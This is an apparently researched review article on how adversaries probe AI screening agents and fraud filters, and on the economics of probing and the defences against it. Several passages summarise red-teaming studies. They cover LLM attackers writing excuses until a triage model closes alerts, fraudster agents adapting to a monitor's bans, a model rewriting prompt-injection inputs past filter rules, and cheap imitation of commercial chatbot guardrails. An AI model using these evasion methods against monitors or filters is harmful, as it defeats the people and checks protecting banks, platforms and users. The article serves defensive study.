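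Tests against adversaries can mislead, because an agent that refuses nearly everyone will look very resistant to probing even though no bank could use it. Both language models in the test were small, and one had only 1.5 billion parameters, so stronger models may make better use of the scores. A revised instruction to the smaller model lowered wrongful refusals in one setting from 85% to 70%, which is still far too high.

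### Learning from banned accomplices

Adversaries can also learn from what happens to each other. *When AI Agents Collude Online* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated social platform on which language models played 100 ordinary users and 10 fraudsters. The fraudsters posted scams, won users' trust in private messages and asked for money. A monitoring agent read everyone's public posts and comments, gave each account a risk score and banned those above a threshold. In the basic test, it reduced the share of users who lost money from 15% to 3%.

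The researchers then let the fraudsters adapt. After each round of bans, the survivors saw their banned accomplices' public actions and changed their own behaviour. Over five rounds, the monitor banned no ordinary users, but its recall, the share of fraudsters it caught, fell from about 90% to about 75%.

With ten fraudsters, a drop of 15 percentage points is only one or two accounts. Some of the drop may also come from differences between runs, since the paper gives a recall of 74.5% for the same monitor in the basic test, where it describes no adaptation of this kind. The absence of wrongful bans is encouraging, but with only 100 ordinary users it is compatible with an error rate of up to 3%, which would mean 30,000 wrongful bans on a platform with a million users.

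The simulation's feedback is realistic. A ban carries no explanation, but a fraud ring can compare the accounts that survived with those that didn't, so each account acts as a probe for the whole group. The fraudsters only need to share what they see, as the applicants for pandemic loans may have done through their friends.

### How agents differ under probing

So far, experiments have measured the features of agents that help an adversary much better than those that help a defender.

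**Text written by the adversary.** A card thief can choose the amount and time of a payment, but a screening agent may also read an explanation that the thief wrote. The thief can change this explanation with almost no effort. Operators can tell an agent to treat such text as information and never as an instruction, as Canale did, but that rule still allows the agent to rely on a false explanation.

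Because the agent considers motive, it can recognise that someone who writes commands to a security system probably has bad intentions, which a filter that only counts features can't do. But the agent can also be swayed by a good excuse. In these tests, crude commands failed and plausible excuses sometimes worked, so considering motive helps mainly when the agent can check it.

**Reasons and questions.** Canale's attacker saw no reasons or questions from the agent. An attacker who could read them might have done better, but none of these experiments compared attackers with and without that access. The two compliance agents write their reasons for staff, which protects the agents as long as nobody copies those reasons into a letter to the customer.

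A longer conversation gives an adversary more chances to persuade the target. When Ren and colleagues had the model DeepSeek-R1 play the fraudsters, 11% of private conversations ended in a payment within five rounds and 60% within 40. The targets were simulated users, not screening agents, and the success rate depended heavily on their strength. When a different model played the fraudster, the fraud succeeded in 46% of conversations with the weakest type of user and in none with the strongest.

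More messages can also help the defender, because a fraudster eventually has to ask for something. With text alone, Jiang and colleagues' agent refused 77.5% of the scripted frauds after one message, and between 85% and 95% after four, depending on the model and the set of cases.

Resubmitting an unchanged case can work if the agent's verdicts vary. If an agent wrongly accepts a particular case 5% of the time and its answers are independent, someone who submits the case ten times has about a 40% chance of getting it through. When Canale repeated one run, the model gave all 169 alerts the same verdicts as before. But Gemini 4 changed its verdict on the eighth attack, even though Canale had set its temperature to zero, which should remove most of the randomness.

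**Outside checks.** An agent that can look things up can check an explanation rather than trust it. In *AMLBench*, Fu, Xiang and colleagues (2026) gave agents the first clues from 24 real cryptocurrency thefts and let them search 5.05 million transfers for the stolen money. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the agent's searches turned up an average of 85% of each case's laundering transfers, and 81% of the transfers it finally reported were correct.

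A thief can't edit these records afterwards, which makes them better evidence than a customer's story. But the thief chose where to send the money, and about one in five of the reported transfers was wrong. An agent that relied on these records alone would block some innocent accounts. Web searches are even weaker evidence, because the subject may have written some of the pages.

Canale's triage model judged each attempt without any record of the earlier ones. A human analyst who saw the same activity eight times with eight different explanations would find it far more suspicious than any one of the explanations. An agent with access to its past cases could detect this pattern too, and detectors that judge whole sequences already do better than those that judge one message at a time. Torres and colleagues' system retrieves similar past cases, but it uses them to judge the current alert and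 doesn't look for signs of probing. Canale suggests linking an attacker's noisy attempts but didn't test it. Until someone does, it isn't clear how much of the attacker's success depended on the agent having no record of earlier attempts.

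## What probing costs and how agents change it

Canale's simulated attacker lost nothing when an attempt failed, but a real attacker pays for every attempt and may then need a new account, card or phone number. Probing is worthwhile only if the method it uncovers earns more than the search cost, so a screener can deter probing even if a determined attacker could eventually fool it.

### A simple account

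The account below adapts Debenedetti and colleagues' cost formula. It replaces the cost of being flagged with the price of the identities the adversary loses, and adds the income from success.

cost of a working method = (*n* × *c*) + (*k* × *a*)

value of a working method = *g* × *m*

| Quantity | Meaning | Defences that act on it |
|---|---|---|
| *n*, probes | Cases submitted before a method works | Withholding scores and reasons; choosing which cases go to review |
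| *c*, cost per probe | Model fees, payment fees and the adversary's time | Posting limits; delayed answers |
| *k*, identities lost | Accounts, cards or phone numbers used up by flagged probes | Stateful detection; closing linked accounts together |
| *a*, price of an identity | What a replacement costs | Phone, document and payment checks at sign-up |
| *g*, gain per accepted case | Income from one accepted case, after running costs | Low limits for new accounts; delayed payouts |
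| *m*, cases passed | Accepted cases before the screener changes | Faster detection; frequent retraining and rule changes |

Probing is profitable when *g* × *m* exceeds the cost. A screener that reveals less raises *n*, which also raises *k* because some of the extra probes get flagged. In Gaikwad's worst case, a learning adversary needs 66 probes under boundary abstention and 9,500 under random abstention. If half the probes were flagged and each flag cost the adversary a $0.10 account, the losses would be $3.30 under the first rule and $475 under the second. A fraudster who expects to make thousands of dollars could afford either.

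### What an account costs

Many platforms verify new users by texting a code to their phones, and there is now a market for phone numbers that can receive these codes. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a paper in *Science*, introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the daily price of these verifications in 197 countries and for more than 500 platforms.

The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* lists average prices per verification for the year to July 2025. A verification cost $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia. The worldwide average was $0.08 for Shopify, $0.10 for X, $0.12 for Amazon and $1.02 for WhatsApp.

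The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules requiring photo ID. Such rules help a platform only if a number's country matters there. Someone can use a Facebook account registered with a cheap Russian number to post about an American election. WhatsApp and Telegram accounts are tied to visible phone numbers, so buyers often need local ones. In the 30 days before national elections, prices rose by an average of 15% for WhatsApp and 12% for Telegram.

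These list prices understate what a working account costs. When the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and over 90% of the time with another. If a buyer paid the US average of $0.26 for every try, a working account would cost $1.24 from the first vendor and at most $0.29 from the second. Much of the difference came from the type of SIM, since many platforms now block virtual numbers. Some platforms also ban an internet address after a failed registration.

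For payment fraud, the index gives only a minimum cost, because opening a bank account usually takes identity documents as well as a phone number, and a card thief needs stolen cards. Stolen cards are plentiful too. Recorded Future counted more than 10,500 active infections of online shops in 2025 that stole card data from over 23 million transactions. The supply of accounts also seems to be growing. DomainTools' *Account Farmers and Sellers* (2026) reports that websites reselling accounts had kept expanding since December 2024.

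#### A campaign with 24,000 accounts

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic blamed three AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, for copying its Claude models' abilities through 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The copying wasn't an attempt to get past a screener, but it shows how many accounts a well-funded group can use.

The developers reached Claude through resellers that replaced banned accounts with new ones. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with other customers' requests. Phone verifications for 24,000 accounts would cost about $6,200 at the US average price. The 16 million exchanges would cost $16,000 even at an assumed tenth of a cent each. When an account survives for hundreds of queries, those queries can cost more than the account itself.

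### The falling price of model use

Language models are getting cheaper much faster than accounts plausibly could. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost $0.0004.

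The price of reaching a given benchmark score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, at about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, gives the average fall as 47% a quarter. Roodman and Bye warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice, and none of the five benchmarks tests how well a model writes a believable excuse.

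Model use was already cheap in Canale's test, where a call to the screening model cost between $0.0008 and $0.009. The attacker used the cheaper of the two models, so its calls probably cost a similar amount.

### The price of one success

The adaptive attacker in that test succeeded on 56% of cases within eight attempts, and on 30% with a harness. If it had made all eight attempts on every case, it would have needed about 14 attempts per success without the harness and about 27 with it. These figures are upper limits because the attacker stopped working on a case once it succeeded. The published totals imply that it needed between nine and ten attempts per success without the harness.

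The table uses the upper limits. It assumes that each attempt costs one cent in model fees, and that every refusal costs one identity.

| Price of an identity | 14 attempts per success | 27 attempts per success, with a harness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, as in the simulation | $0.14 | $0.27 |
| $0.10, the average for X | $1.44 | $2.87 |
| $1.02, the average for WhatsApp | $13.40 | $26.79 |
| $4.93, the average in Japan | $64 | $128 |
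| $50, an assumed price for an account with document checks | $650 | $1,300 |

Once attackers have to pay for accounts, the accounts make up most of their cost. If model fees fell 13-fold, an attacker's total cost with $0.10 accounts would drop only from $1.44 to $1.31, and with $50 accounts the saving would be negligible.

Suppose the method brings in $50 per accepted case and passes 20 cases before the screener changes, for a total of $1,000. Probing is then profitable at every identity price in the table except $50, where it earns $350 or loses $300 depending on the harness. At lower prices, probing would remain profitable even if it took twice as many attempts.

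The assumption of 20 cases matters a lot, and nobody has measured the real number. Each of Canale's successes closed the alerts about one attack, and the test didn't show whether the same text would work again. If it worked only once, it would bring in $50, and a price of $4.93 per identity would be enough to make probing unprofitable.

#### Why a failed attempt may not cost one account

The simulation didn't include accounts, so the number lost per refusal is also an assumption. Some platforms allow several violations before closing an account. If accounts were closed at the seventh violation, as Debenedetti and colleagues assumed for Facebook, 13 refusals would use up fewer than two accounts, and a success at Japanese prices would cost about $9 instead of $64. If the operator instead found and closed ten linked accounts after each refusal, a success would cost about $640. The highest total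 is about 70 times the lowest, although the screener is equally easy to fool in both cases.

For the intruder Canale simulated, a refusal could be worse than losing an account. The model classified the case as malicious in most attempts, and on a real network that could prompt an analyst to end the intrusion. The attacker might then get only one try, with a 22% chance of success.

Fraudsters with many interchangeable cases may not keep retrying any one of them. First attempts succeeded once in every 4.5 tries, so most of the tries went to cases that the model had already refused. A defence that looks for repeated versions of one case would miss a fraudster who submits each case only once.

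### What agents offer adversaries

Automation saves an adversary much more in labour than it adds in model fees. Suppose a person takes five minutes to write each new explanation and values an hour at $12. Fourteen attempts then cost $14 in time, about ten times the price of the 13 accounts lost at $0.10 each. A model can write the same texts for a few cents. Canale's test shows that a small model can run the whole search without human help, but the labour figures here are guesses, and nobody seems to have measured how much time real fraudsters save.

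An adversary can also rent the model that a screening agent uses and test explanations on it in private, much as malware authors test files on a counter-antivirus service. Suppose these tests weeded out enough bad explanations for half of the live attempts to succeed. The adversary would then lose one identity per success instead of 13, saving about $59 at $4.93 per identity. That would pay for 5,900 private tests at one cent each. Cheaper models therefore help an adversary mainly by making private tests an affordable substitute for live probes. Copying a screener can also be cheap. In *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack*, Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) closely imitated the content filters of three commercial chatbots for under $85 in fees.

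A rented model, however, comes without the operator's instructions, customer records and harness, which can all change the result. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested banking agents in 3,120 simulated episodes, keeping each language model the same while changing the software around it. The software changes shifted the rate of conduct violations by up to 11.5 percentage points for one model and made no difference for another. The experiment measured an agent's own misconduct, not its ability to catch fraud, so it gives only indirect evidence about private testing. It suggests that how well a rented model predicts a screener's behavior could vary from bank to bank.

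### What agents offer defenders

Taktile (2026), which sells decision software to financial firms, assumes that a manual check of a business customer takes 30 minutes at $80 an hour, or $40. That is over 4,000 times the price of Canale's most expensive model call. This comparison understates the cost of using a model because it leaves out searches, mistakes and the staff who handle escalated cases.

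Reading everything can still be expensive, because a defender pays to examine honest cases as well as bad ones. Canale's software passed 85 of 422,509 daily events to the model as alerts. At the measured prices, reading those alerts costs less than a dollar a day, while reading every event separately would cost between about $340 and $3,800 a day for a company of 200 people. A 13-fold fall in price would reduce that to between about $26 and $290 a day, which could let defenders examine many more events.

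Speed may limit banks' use of these models more than price does. The stronger model took about six seconds per alert and the cheaper one just under a second, while a bank usually approves or declines a card payment in about two seconds. A bank could use the stronger model to review a payment afterwards, but it would be too slow for deciding whether to approve one.

There is very little public evidence on costs in fraud screening. Gabani (2026), in *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows*, reviewed 18 sources on fraud and investigation and found that none reported a dollar cost or a clean measurement of delay per decision. Canale reports both, but for network security. The claim that banks could afford to have a model read every case is therefore plausible but largely untested.

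Agents might also help defenders link attempts, for example by noticing that ten accounts have told versions of the same story. This would change *k*, which made the largest difference in the worked example. The evidence that defenders can link accounts comes from methods other than this one. Anthropic found accounts that shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times, and says it traced some of them to individual researchers. It could report only the networks it found, so the case doesn't show how many it missed.

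A screening agent may also be quicker to change than a conventional classifier. Gabani describes a proposal called Policy-as-Prompt, in which a platform writes its moderation policy as instructions to a model and so needs less new training data. If a fraudster's method gets 20 cases a day past screening, each worth $5, changing the rule after two days instead of ten would cut the fraudster's income from $1,000 to $200. This benefit has been argued for but not measured. An operator in a hurry may also skip the tests that would show whether the new wording blocks honest customers.

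Adversaries can notice changes and respond to them quickly. Gabani mentions AI Watchman, a 2025 project that detected unannounced changes in moderation policy by tracking what models refused over time. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. MiniMax was pursuing a better model rather than getting around a new defence, but its speed suggests that a rule change might not delay a well-organised adversary for long.

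### When many firms share a model

If several firms build their screeners on the same model, an adversary may be able to use one method against all of them. Let *F* be the number of firms and *t* the chance that a method found at one firm works at another. If the firms are otherwise alike, the expected value of the method becomes

*g* × *m* × (1 + *t* × (*F* − 1)).

If a method that works at one firm has a 30% chance of working at each of nine others, its expected value is 3.7 times its value at the first firm alone. In the earlier example, that raises its value from $1,000 to $3,700, so probing would be profitable even with a harness and $50 identities.

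There seems to be no public measure of how many banks or platforms use the same model for screening, and no test of how often a method that gets past one complete system also gets past another. The nearest evidence comes from tests of models alone, not of a bank's full screener. Gabani cites a large competition in which people hid instructions in material that an AI system would read. Attacks worked on all 13 leading models, in 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts, and carried over between providers. The explanations from Canale's test also kept some of their effect on a different model. Using different vendors may therefore protect firms less than they would hope.

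Sharing a vendor could also help defenders if they pool what they learn. Suppose an evasion method works at ten firms, and each firm has a 5% chance per day of discovering it. A firm working alone takes 20 days on average, so the method stays usable for a total of 200 days across the ten firms. If the first discovery led all ten to block the method, it would last only about 2.5 days at each firm, or 25 days in total, slightly more than the 20 days it would last if only one firm used the model.

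This calculation assumes that the firms' discoveries are independent and that one fix works for all of them. A model vendor might see several banks receiving similar explanations, but it wouldn't necessarily learn which customers turned out to be fraudsters. The banks learn that later from complaints and investigations. Defenders are worst off when they share a model but not those findings, because the adversary can reuse what it learned at the next bank, which has no record of the attack.

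## Defences in operation

Banks say little in public about how they respond to probing, so many of the most open accounts of these defences come from companies that run online games. Cheat makers sell programs that aim a player's weapon or reveal hidden opponents. They test new versions against a game's anti-cheat system, much as malware authors test against antivirus products. Mistakes can do more harm at a bank, where a wrongly blocked customer may be unable to pay the rent, than in a game, where a wrongly banned player loses a game account.

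### Hidden and misleading responses

An operator can let an adversary believe that a blocked case succeeded, as Facebook did by showing suspected phishers messages that nobody else received. Stein and colleagues also mention "subverting attack canaries", which presumably means falsifying the results of the test messages that attackers use to check whether a campaign still works.

Silently discarding a suspected phisher's messages has almost no downside for the operator when the suspicion is right. When it is wrong, an honest person waits for a reply to a message that nobody received, and doesn't appeal because nothing looks wrong. A careful phisher would send a copy to a second account to see whether it arrived. To keep the blocking hidden, the operator would have to recognise that account as the phisher's too and deliver the copy.

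Activision's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat Progress Report* (2023) describes a more elaborate version in the game Call of Duty. The company lets some confirmed cheaters keep playing so it can study their software, while limiting the harm they can do. One method adds decoy characters that copy a real player's movements and that only the cheater can detect. Activision can also probe a suspected cheater by hiding a decoy nearby. An honest player won't notice it, so anyone who reacts is probably using a cheat.

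Activision dropped another method, which slowed cheaters and scrambled their controls, because it distracted honest players who encountered those cheaters. The decoys avoid that problem, but a cheater could probably identify the decoys by comparing the cheating account's screen with an honest account's screen in the same match.

Banks can't easily fake an approval, because a shop might ship the goods, but they could falsify fraud scores that don't affect any decision. *Fraud Score Manipulation in Self-Defense of Adversarial Artificial Intelligence Learning* (Zoldi and Liu, 2021), a patent held by the credit-scoring company FICO, describes one method. Suppose a bank investigates every transaction that scores 950 or more. The system picks some transactions that score just under 950 and swaps their scores with those of transactions near zero. It then does the same with the next-highest and next-lowest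 bands. The bank's alerts stay the same, but an adversary who trains a surrogate model on the scores learns a partly false pattern.

In FICO's own simulation, the adversary had a surrogate model trained on a million real card transactions and attempted frauds that it expected to score between 930 and 950. Without swapping, 76% of them got through. The heaviest swapping reduced that to 65%. If the thief loses a card each time a fraud is detected, the loss per successful fraud rises from 0.32 cards to 0.54, an increase of about 70%.

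Most thieves see only an approval or a refusal, so false scores wouldn't affect them. Withholding scores, as Bursztein recommends, is also simpler. False scores make more sense if many companies need scores and any of them might leak what it receives. The patent is not evidence that any bank has used the method.

### Delayed bans

Riot Games, which makes Valorant and League of Legends, often detects a cheater immediately but waits before banning the account. Chavez explains in *Vanguard x VALORANT* that immediate bans would let cheat developers "A/B test our detections". A developer could change one part of a program, open a new account and quickly learn whether the change avoided detection.

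Valve, another games company, has also delayed bans. Techdirt's *Valve* (2014) quotes the company's head, Gabe Newell, on a check for signs that a paid cheat had contacted the cheat's licensing server. Valve marked the players it caught for a future ban and later banned 570. Cheat developers found a way around the check after 13 days. They might have found it sooner if Valve had banned players immediately, but nobody can tell from one case.

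Some companies ban tens of thousands of accounts at once, which hides when the system detected each one. But companies don't always delay these bans on purpose. Blizzard, the maker of World of Warcraft, says it bans in waves because sophisticated cheats take extra effort to analyse, after which it uses new detection criteria to act against many accounts.

A cheat developer can still run ten versions on ten accounts and see which ones avoid a ban in the next wave. Delaying bans doesn't prevent this experiment but does slow it, as delay also slows a search for a fraud filter's limit. According to Riot Games' */dev*, Riot also hides its signals behind "seemingly arbitrary bans", which would make the surviving versions a less reliable guide to what escapes detection.

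Delaying bans harms other players. Riot developer mirageofpenguins reports in */dev* that cheaters in League of Legends used to play more than 45 games before a ban and now play fewer than ten. Most of the remaining delay is deliberate, because faster bans would prompt faster updates to the cheats. A League match has five players on each side, so a cheater who plays nine games can still spoil them for up to 45 opponents.

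As a partial remedy, Activision's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat Update* (2025) announced that when the company bans a cheater from ranked matches, it gives back the ranking points that other players lost to that person over the previous two weeks. Riot was planning something similar. A games company can restore points for free, but a bank that let a known thief keep spending for two weeks would have to repay real money. The bank could delay its answer more safely by holding the payment, but honest customers would have to wait too.

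None of these companies seems to have published a comparison of immediate and delayed bans. But their staff can see how quickly cheats change after a ban, so their agreement is some evidence.

### Making attempts more expensive

Activision requires players to provide a mobile phone number for certain PC games. Riot identifies the player's computer, so a banned cheater can't simply return on the same machine with a new account. It also makes some suspicious players turn on extra Windows security features before they can play again.

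These measures make new identities harder to obtain, and adversaries often respond by stealing existing ones. In a */dev* post about League of Legends in 2019, Riot Games said most cheaters were using "a seemingly endless supply of stolen accounts". The number of devices used for cheating had barely changed that year, despite the bans. In Valorant, Riot later reversed 4% of its cheating bans because the accounts had been stolen. If that rate applied to all 3.6 million cheating bans in the game's first four years, about 144,000 people temporarily lost their accounts because of theft.

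Valve keeps a ban in place even if someone else was using the account. This stops cheaters from blaming another user, an excuse Riot says is common, but it also punishes people whose accounts were stolen. Identity checks can also hurt honest people who lack a suitable phone number or who bought a used computer from a banned cheater. Riot lists the second case among its three reasons for reversing bans.

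Rate limits have a similar weakness. Stein and colleagues found that attackers ran fake accounts in parallel to get around the limit on each one. Facebook therefore tried to close fake accounts before they became useful, so that attackers got nothing for their money. Riot did the same when it removed 3.5 million bot accounts from League of Legends before they were sold. However, Wowhead's *Combating Botting and Exploitative Accounts in Season of Discovery Phase 2* quotes World of Warcraft's developers as saying that bot activity may even increase after a ban wave, as bot farms open new accounts.

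Another approach relies on features that an adversary can't change without losing some of the benefit. *Identify As A Human Does* (2024) tests a system called HAWK, which detects cheating from how a person plays rather than by looking for a particular cheat program. A cheater can disguise a program, but has to give up some of its advantage to play like an honest person. HAWK's results stayed within a narrow range over about three cycles of bans, even as the cheats changed. But the cheat makers were apparently responding to the game's existing defences, so it isn't clear how well HAWK would work against someone trying to fool it.

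Riot's records offer some evidence about a defence that cheat makers did know about. After the company made it harder for cheats to read League of Legends' memory, many cheaters switched to programs that read the screen, which worked less well. Cheaters' advantage over honest players shrank slightly, though other changes to the game may also have contributed. A smaller advantage lowers *g*, the gain per accepted case in the earlier cost formula.

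### Updating quickly

The faster defenders update a filter, the less time an adversary has to exploit a method that works. In *CAITLYN*, Liang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could write new filter rules automatically. Their filter checks text that an AI agent reads, such as web pages and files, for malicious instructions. When an attack gets through, a language model drafts a rule to catch it. A checking program then tests the draft rule on attacks and harmless text, and rejects the rule if it performs badly.

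The researchers then gave another language model the source code of the filter's four newest rules, along with 113 malicious inputs that the filter had blocked. The model could rewrite each input up to five times, and after each try the researchers told it whether the filter had blocked the new version.

| Outcome | Inputs |
|---|---|
| Contained text the attacker couldn't change and the rules could match | 50 |
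| Got past the filter within five tries | 38 |
| Still blocked after five tries | 25 |

The attacker succeeded with 60% of the inputs it could usefully rewrite. The researchers didn't check whether those rewritten inputs would still have misled an agent, so the number of working attacks may be lower. They gave the 38 successful inputs to the updating system, which produced one new rule that caught them all. False positives on harmless text rose from 0.4% to 2.0%.

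The update is less impressive than it sounds, because the system wrote the rule from the same 38 inputs it then had to catch. The researchers didn't report a second round in which the attacker could respond. The increase in false positives is also uncertain. The published false-positive rates are all multiples of 0.4%, which suggests that there were only 250 harmless texts and that the number wrongly blocked rose from one to five. If the rates held on a service that handled 100,000 harmless texts a day, the update would block another 1,600 a day.

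New rules don't always increase false positives. In a separate experiment, Liang and colleagues added rules as new types of attack appeared. The system's detection rate for attacks it hadn't trained on rose from 16% to 30%, while its false positive rate stayed at 1.6%.

Writing a good rule was hard, however. In the main experiment, 59 of 77 attempts produced no acceptable rule. The other attempts produced 24 rules, of which 20 were too broad or were otherwise dropped in the final filtering. The remaining four cut the attacks' success rate from about 78% to 39%, but most of the improvement came from three types of attack. Four other types worked nearly as well as before. An operator who updates quickly may therefore fix one weakness while leaving similar ones open.

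### Limits on what an agent can decide

In Canale's simulation, fixed rules prevented the language model from closing the riskiest alerts. Games companies use similar limits. Activision uses a machine-learning system to look for suspicious play in match recordings, but people confirm its findings before the company punishes anyone. Player reports can't trigger a punishment on their own either. That matters because over 60% of the cheating reports in one Call of Duty game were against console players, who make up a very small share of the cheaters Activision detects.

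Activision moves suspicious accounts into a separate pool of matches while it investigates them. Less than 0.15% of players are in this pool at any time, but anyone who joins a group with one of them has to play there too. The measure is easy to undo, so the company can apply it on weaker evidence than it would need for a ban. A bank could similarly let an agent delay a transfer but require a person to approve closing the account.

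Adversaries can respond by sending enough borderline cases to overwhelm the reviewers. Suppose a bank's staff can review 100 cases a day and honest customers already generate 80. If an adversary adds 200 more, the bank must either make customers wait longer or rush its reviews. Linking the adversary's cases would reduce the work, because one decision could cover many of them.

Operators also have to decide what happens when a check stops working. Liang and colleagues' filter lets text through if a check crashes or takes too long, so that the protected agent can keep working. This gives attackers a reason to cause a crash or delay. A bank could send those cases to review instead, but honest customers would face more delays. The filter also limits automatic updates to ten a day, so that attackers can't run up the operator's bill by triggering them endlessly.

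#### Testing with an adaptive attacker

An operator can find some of these weaknesses by attacking its own system. Before Riot released Valorant on consoles, its staff cheated in internal matches to collect examples for training the detector. The detector caught its first real cheater within hours of the launch, but cheaters began adapting the same weekend.

A test of a screening agent should limit the attacker to a fixed number of queries, because more tries bring more successes, as in Canale's test. Two versions of an agent are comparable only if the attacker gets the same number of tries at each. The tester should also count flagged attempts and run honest cases through the agent to check that it doesn't refuse everyone. After each fix, the attacker should get another turn with new cases.

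Such a test would need about 290 cases per version to reliably tell a 20% success rate from a 30% one, far more than researchers have used so far. Canale had 27 for the weaker model, and Liang and colleagues had 63 that the attacker could usefully rewrite. Cost shouldn't be an obstacle, since 290 cases with eight attempts each would cost about $23 at one cent per attempt, before staff time. There seems to be no public record of a bank or platform regularly testing a screening agent this way.

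### Whether to publish the rules

Advertisers on Google usually pay each time someone clicks their ad. A competitor can click repeatedly to waste an advertiser's money, and a website owner who earns a share of the payment can click the ads on their own site. In 2006, Alexander Tuzhilin, a professor at New York University, examined Google's defences as part of a lawsuit that advertisers had brought over such clicks.

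Tuzhilin's *The Lane's Gifts v. Google Report* describes a dilemma it calls the Fundamental Problem of invalid clicks. A record of a click doesn't reveal what the person intended, so Google has to define invalid clicks by the methods it uses to find them. If Google publishes those methods, dishonest people will exploit them, but if it keeps them secret, advertisers can't check or dispute what they are paying for.

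Some rules are safer to publish than others. Google once charged advertisers for both clicks when someone double-clicked an ad, but later decided the second click was invalid. Publishing the original rule would have given fraudsters little help and would have let advertisers object to the charges sooner.

Tuzhilin suggests two partial solutions. Advertisers could trust Google, although it earns money from every invalid click it fails to remove, or independent auditors could examine advertisers' click records. His own investigation was a third option, in which an outsider inspects the secret rules without publishing them. He visited Google three times, interviewed over a dozen employees and concluded that its efforts were reasonable. But he depended on what Google chose to show him, and he couldn't measure the filters' accuracy because nobody knew the true number of invalid clicks.

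The ClickZ article *Google's Click-Fraud Efforts Deemed ‘Reasonable’* reports that Tuzhilin was surprised to find most of the filters very simple, though they worked reasonably well. This supports the case for keeping the filters secret, since a simple rule is usually easy to avoid once people know it.

Valve won't tell banned players which program triggered a ban because doing so "would only benefit cheat developers". It doesn't accept appeals, but says it removes mistaken bans after its own investigations. PCGamesN's *Sizable VAC ban wave hits supposedly innocent CS2 players* describes a dispute in January 2026 over whether a wave of bans had hit honest players. Valve hadn't commented at the time, so outsiders couldn't tell whether its system had made a mistake or become better at finding cheaters. Fenwick's *AI Moderation and Anti-Cheat Systems Could Become the Next Wave* (2026), a law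 firm's note, suggests that such disputes may increasingly go to court.

Secrecy also makes errors harder to count. Riot says that fewer than one in 10,000 of its League of Legends bans were false positives, which would be at most 17 of the first 175,000. The figure excludes stolen accounts and second-hand hardware, and includes only the mistakes that Riot recognised. An innocent player who doesn't know the reason for a ban has little evidence to offer in an appeal.

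### Laws that require reasons or silence

Lawmakers have resolved this dilemma differently for different decisions.

| Law | What the affected person learns | Important limit |
|---|---|---|
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | The main reasons for a refusal of credit, or how to request them | The lender doesn't have to explain how each factor counted |
| Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act | Why a platform restricted their content or account, whether it used automation and how to appeal | Deceptive, high-volume commercial content is exempt |
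| US Bank Secrecy Act | Nothing about whether the bank has reported them as suspicious | The secrecy covers the report, not every decision about the account |

US credit rules require a lender to give specific reasons for turning down an applicant, such as income or length of residence, rather than just saying that the score was too low. Official guidance allows the lender to write "length of residence" without saying how long would have been enough. An honest applicant can then check that item for an error, and an adversary learns which feature mattered but not its threshold. The counterfactuals in Gaikwad's experiments revealed much more.

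Facebook hid phishers' messages from others without telling the phishers. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform in the EU usually has to tell the author when it hides a public post or makes it less visible. The Act exempts deceptive commercial content, so platforms don't have to notify many spammers. But a platform may misclassify an honest business as a spammer and give it no explanation.

Banks have to keep suspicious-transaction reports secret because a warned customer could move the money or destroy evidence. Secrecy also protects the employees who file the reports and deprives launderers of feedback. But a report records only a suspicion, and an innocent customer who doesn't know about it can't answer it. A cautious bank may also give no reason for closing an account, in case the explanation reveals that it filed a report.

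If a bank refuses a loan because a payslip looks forged, one law may require it to explain the refusal and another may require it to conceal the report it files. It can do both by saying that it couldn't verify the applicant's income. A fraudster learns from this that the payslip failed, but not what was wrong with it.

#### Evidence on the effects of giving reasons

The clearest evidence that explanations help adversaries comes from simulations such as Gaikwad's tests of counterfactuals. No public study seems to have measured fraud before and after a bank or platform began explaining its decisions.

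The effect of announcing a detection method is hard to measure. In 2023, Activision announced that it could detect devices that give console players an unfair advantage. Detected use fell by 59% in two weeks, but cheat makers began looking for ways around the detection as soon as they heard about it. Activision measured the decline with its own detector, so anyone who had learned to hide a device would have counted as having stopped using one. The announcement may have deterred cheating, helped cheaters evade detection, or done both.

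The evidence that information helps people correct mistakes is somewhat better. In a 2012 study by the US Federal Trade Commission, about 1,000 people checked their credit reports with expert help, and about one in five got at least one report corrected. People who receive only a short refusal notice probably find fewer errors, but without the notice many would have no reason to look. Secret rules can also lead to mistaken refusals, as they did in Ghalme and colleagues' simulations.

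Explanations may also reduce later violations. In 2019, Shagun Jhaver, Amy Bruckman and Eric Gilbert studied millions of Reddit posts and found that people who received an explanation for a removal were less likely to have later posts removed. But moderators chose when to explain, and may have favoured people who seemed willing to learn. Fewer removals could also mean that some users had learned to avoid detection. To find out, researchers would have to check whether the later posts followed the rules.
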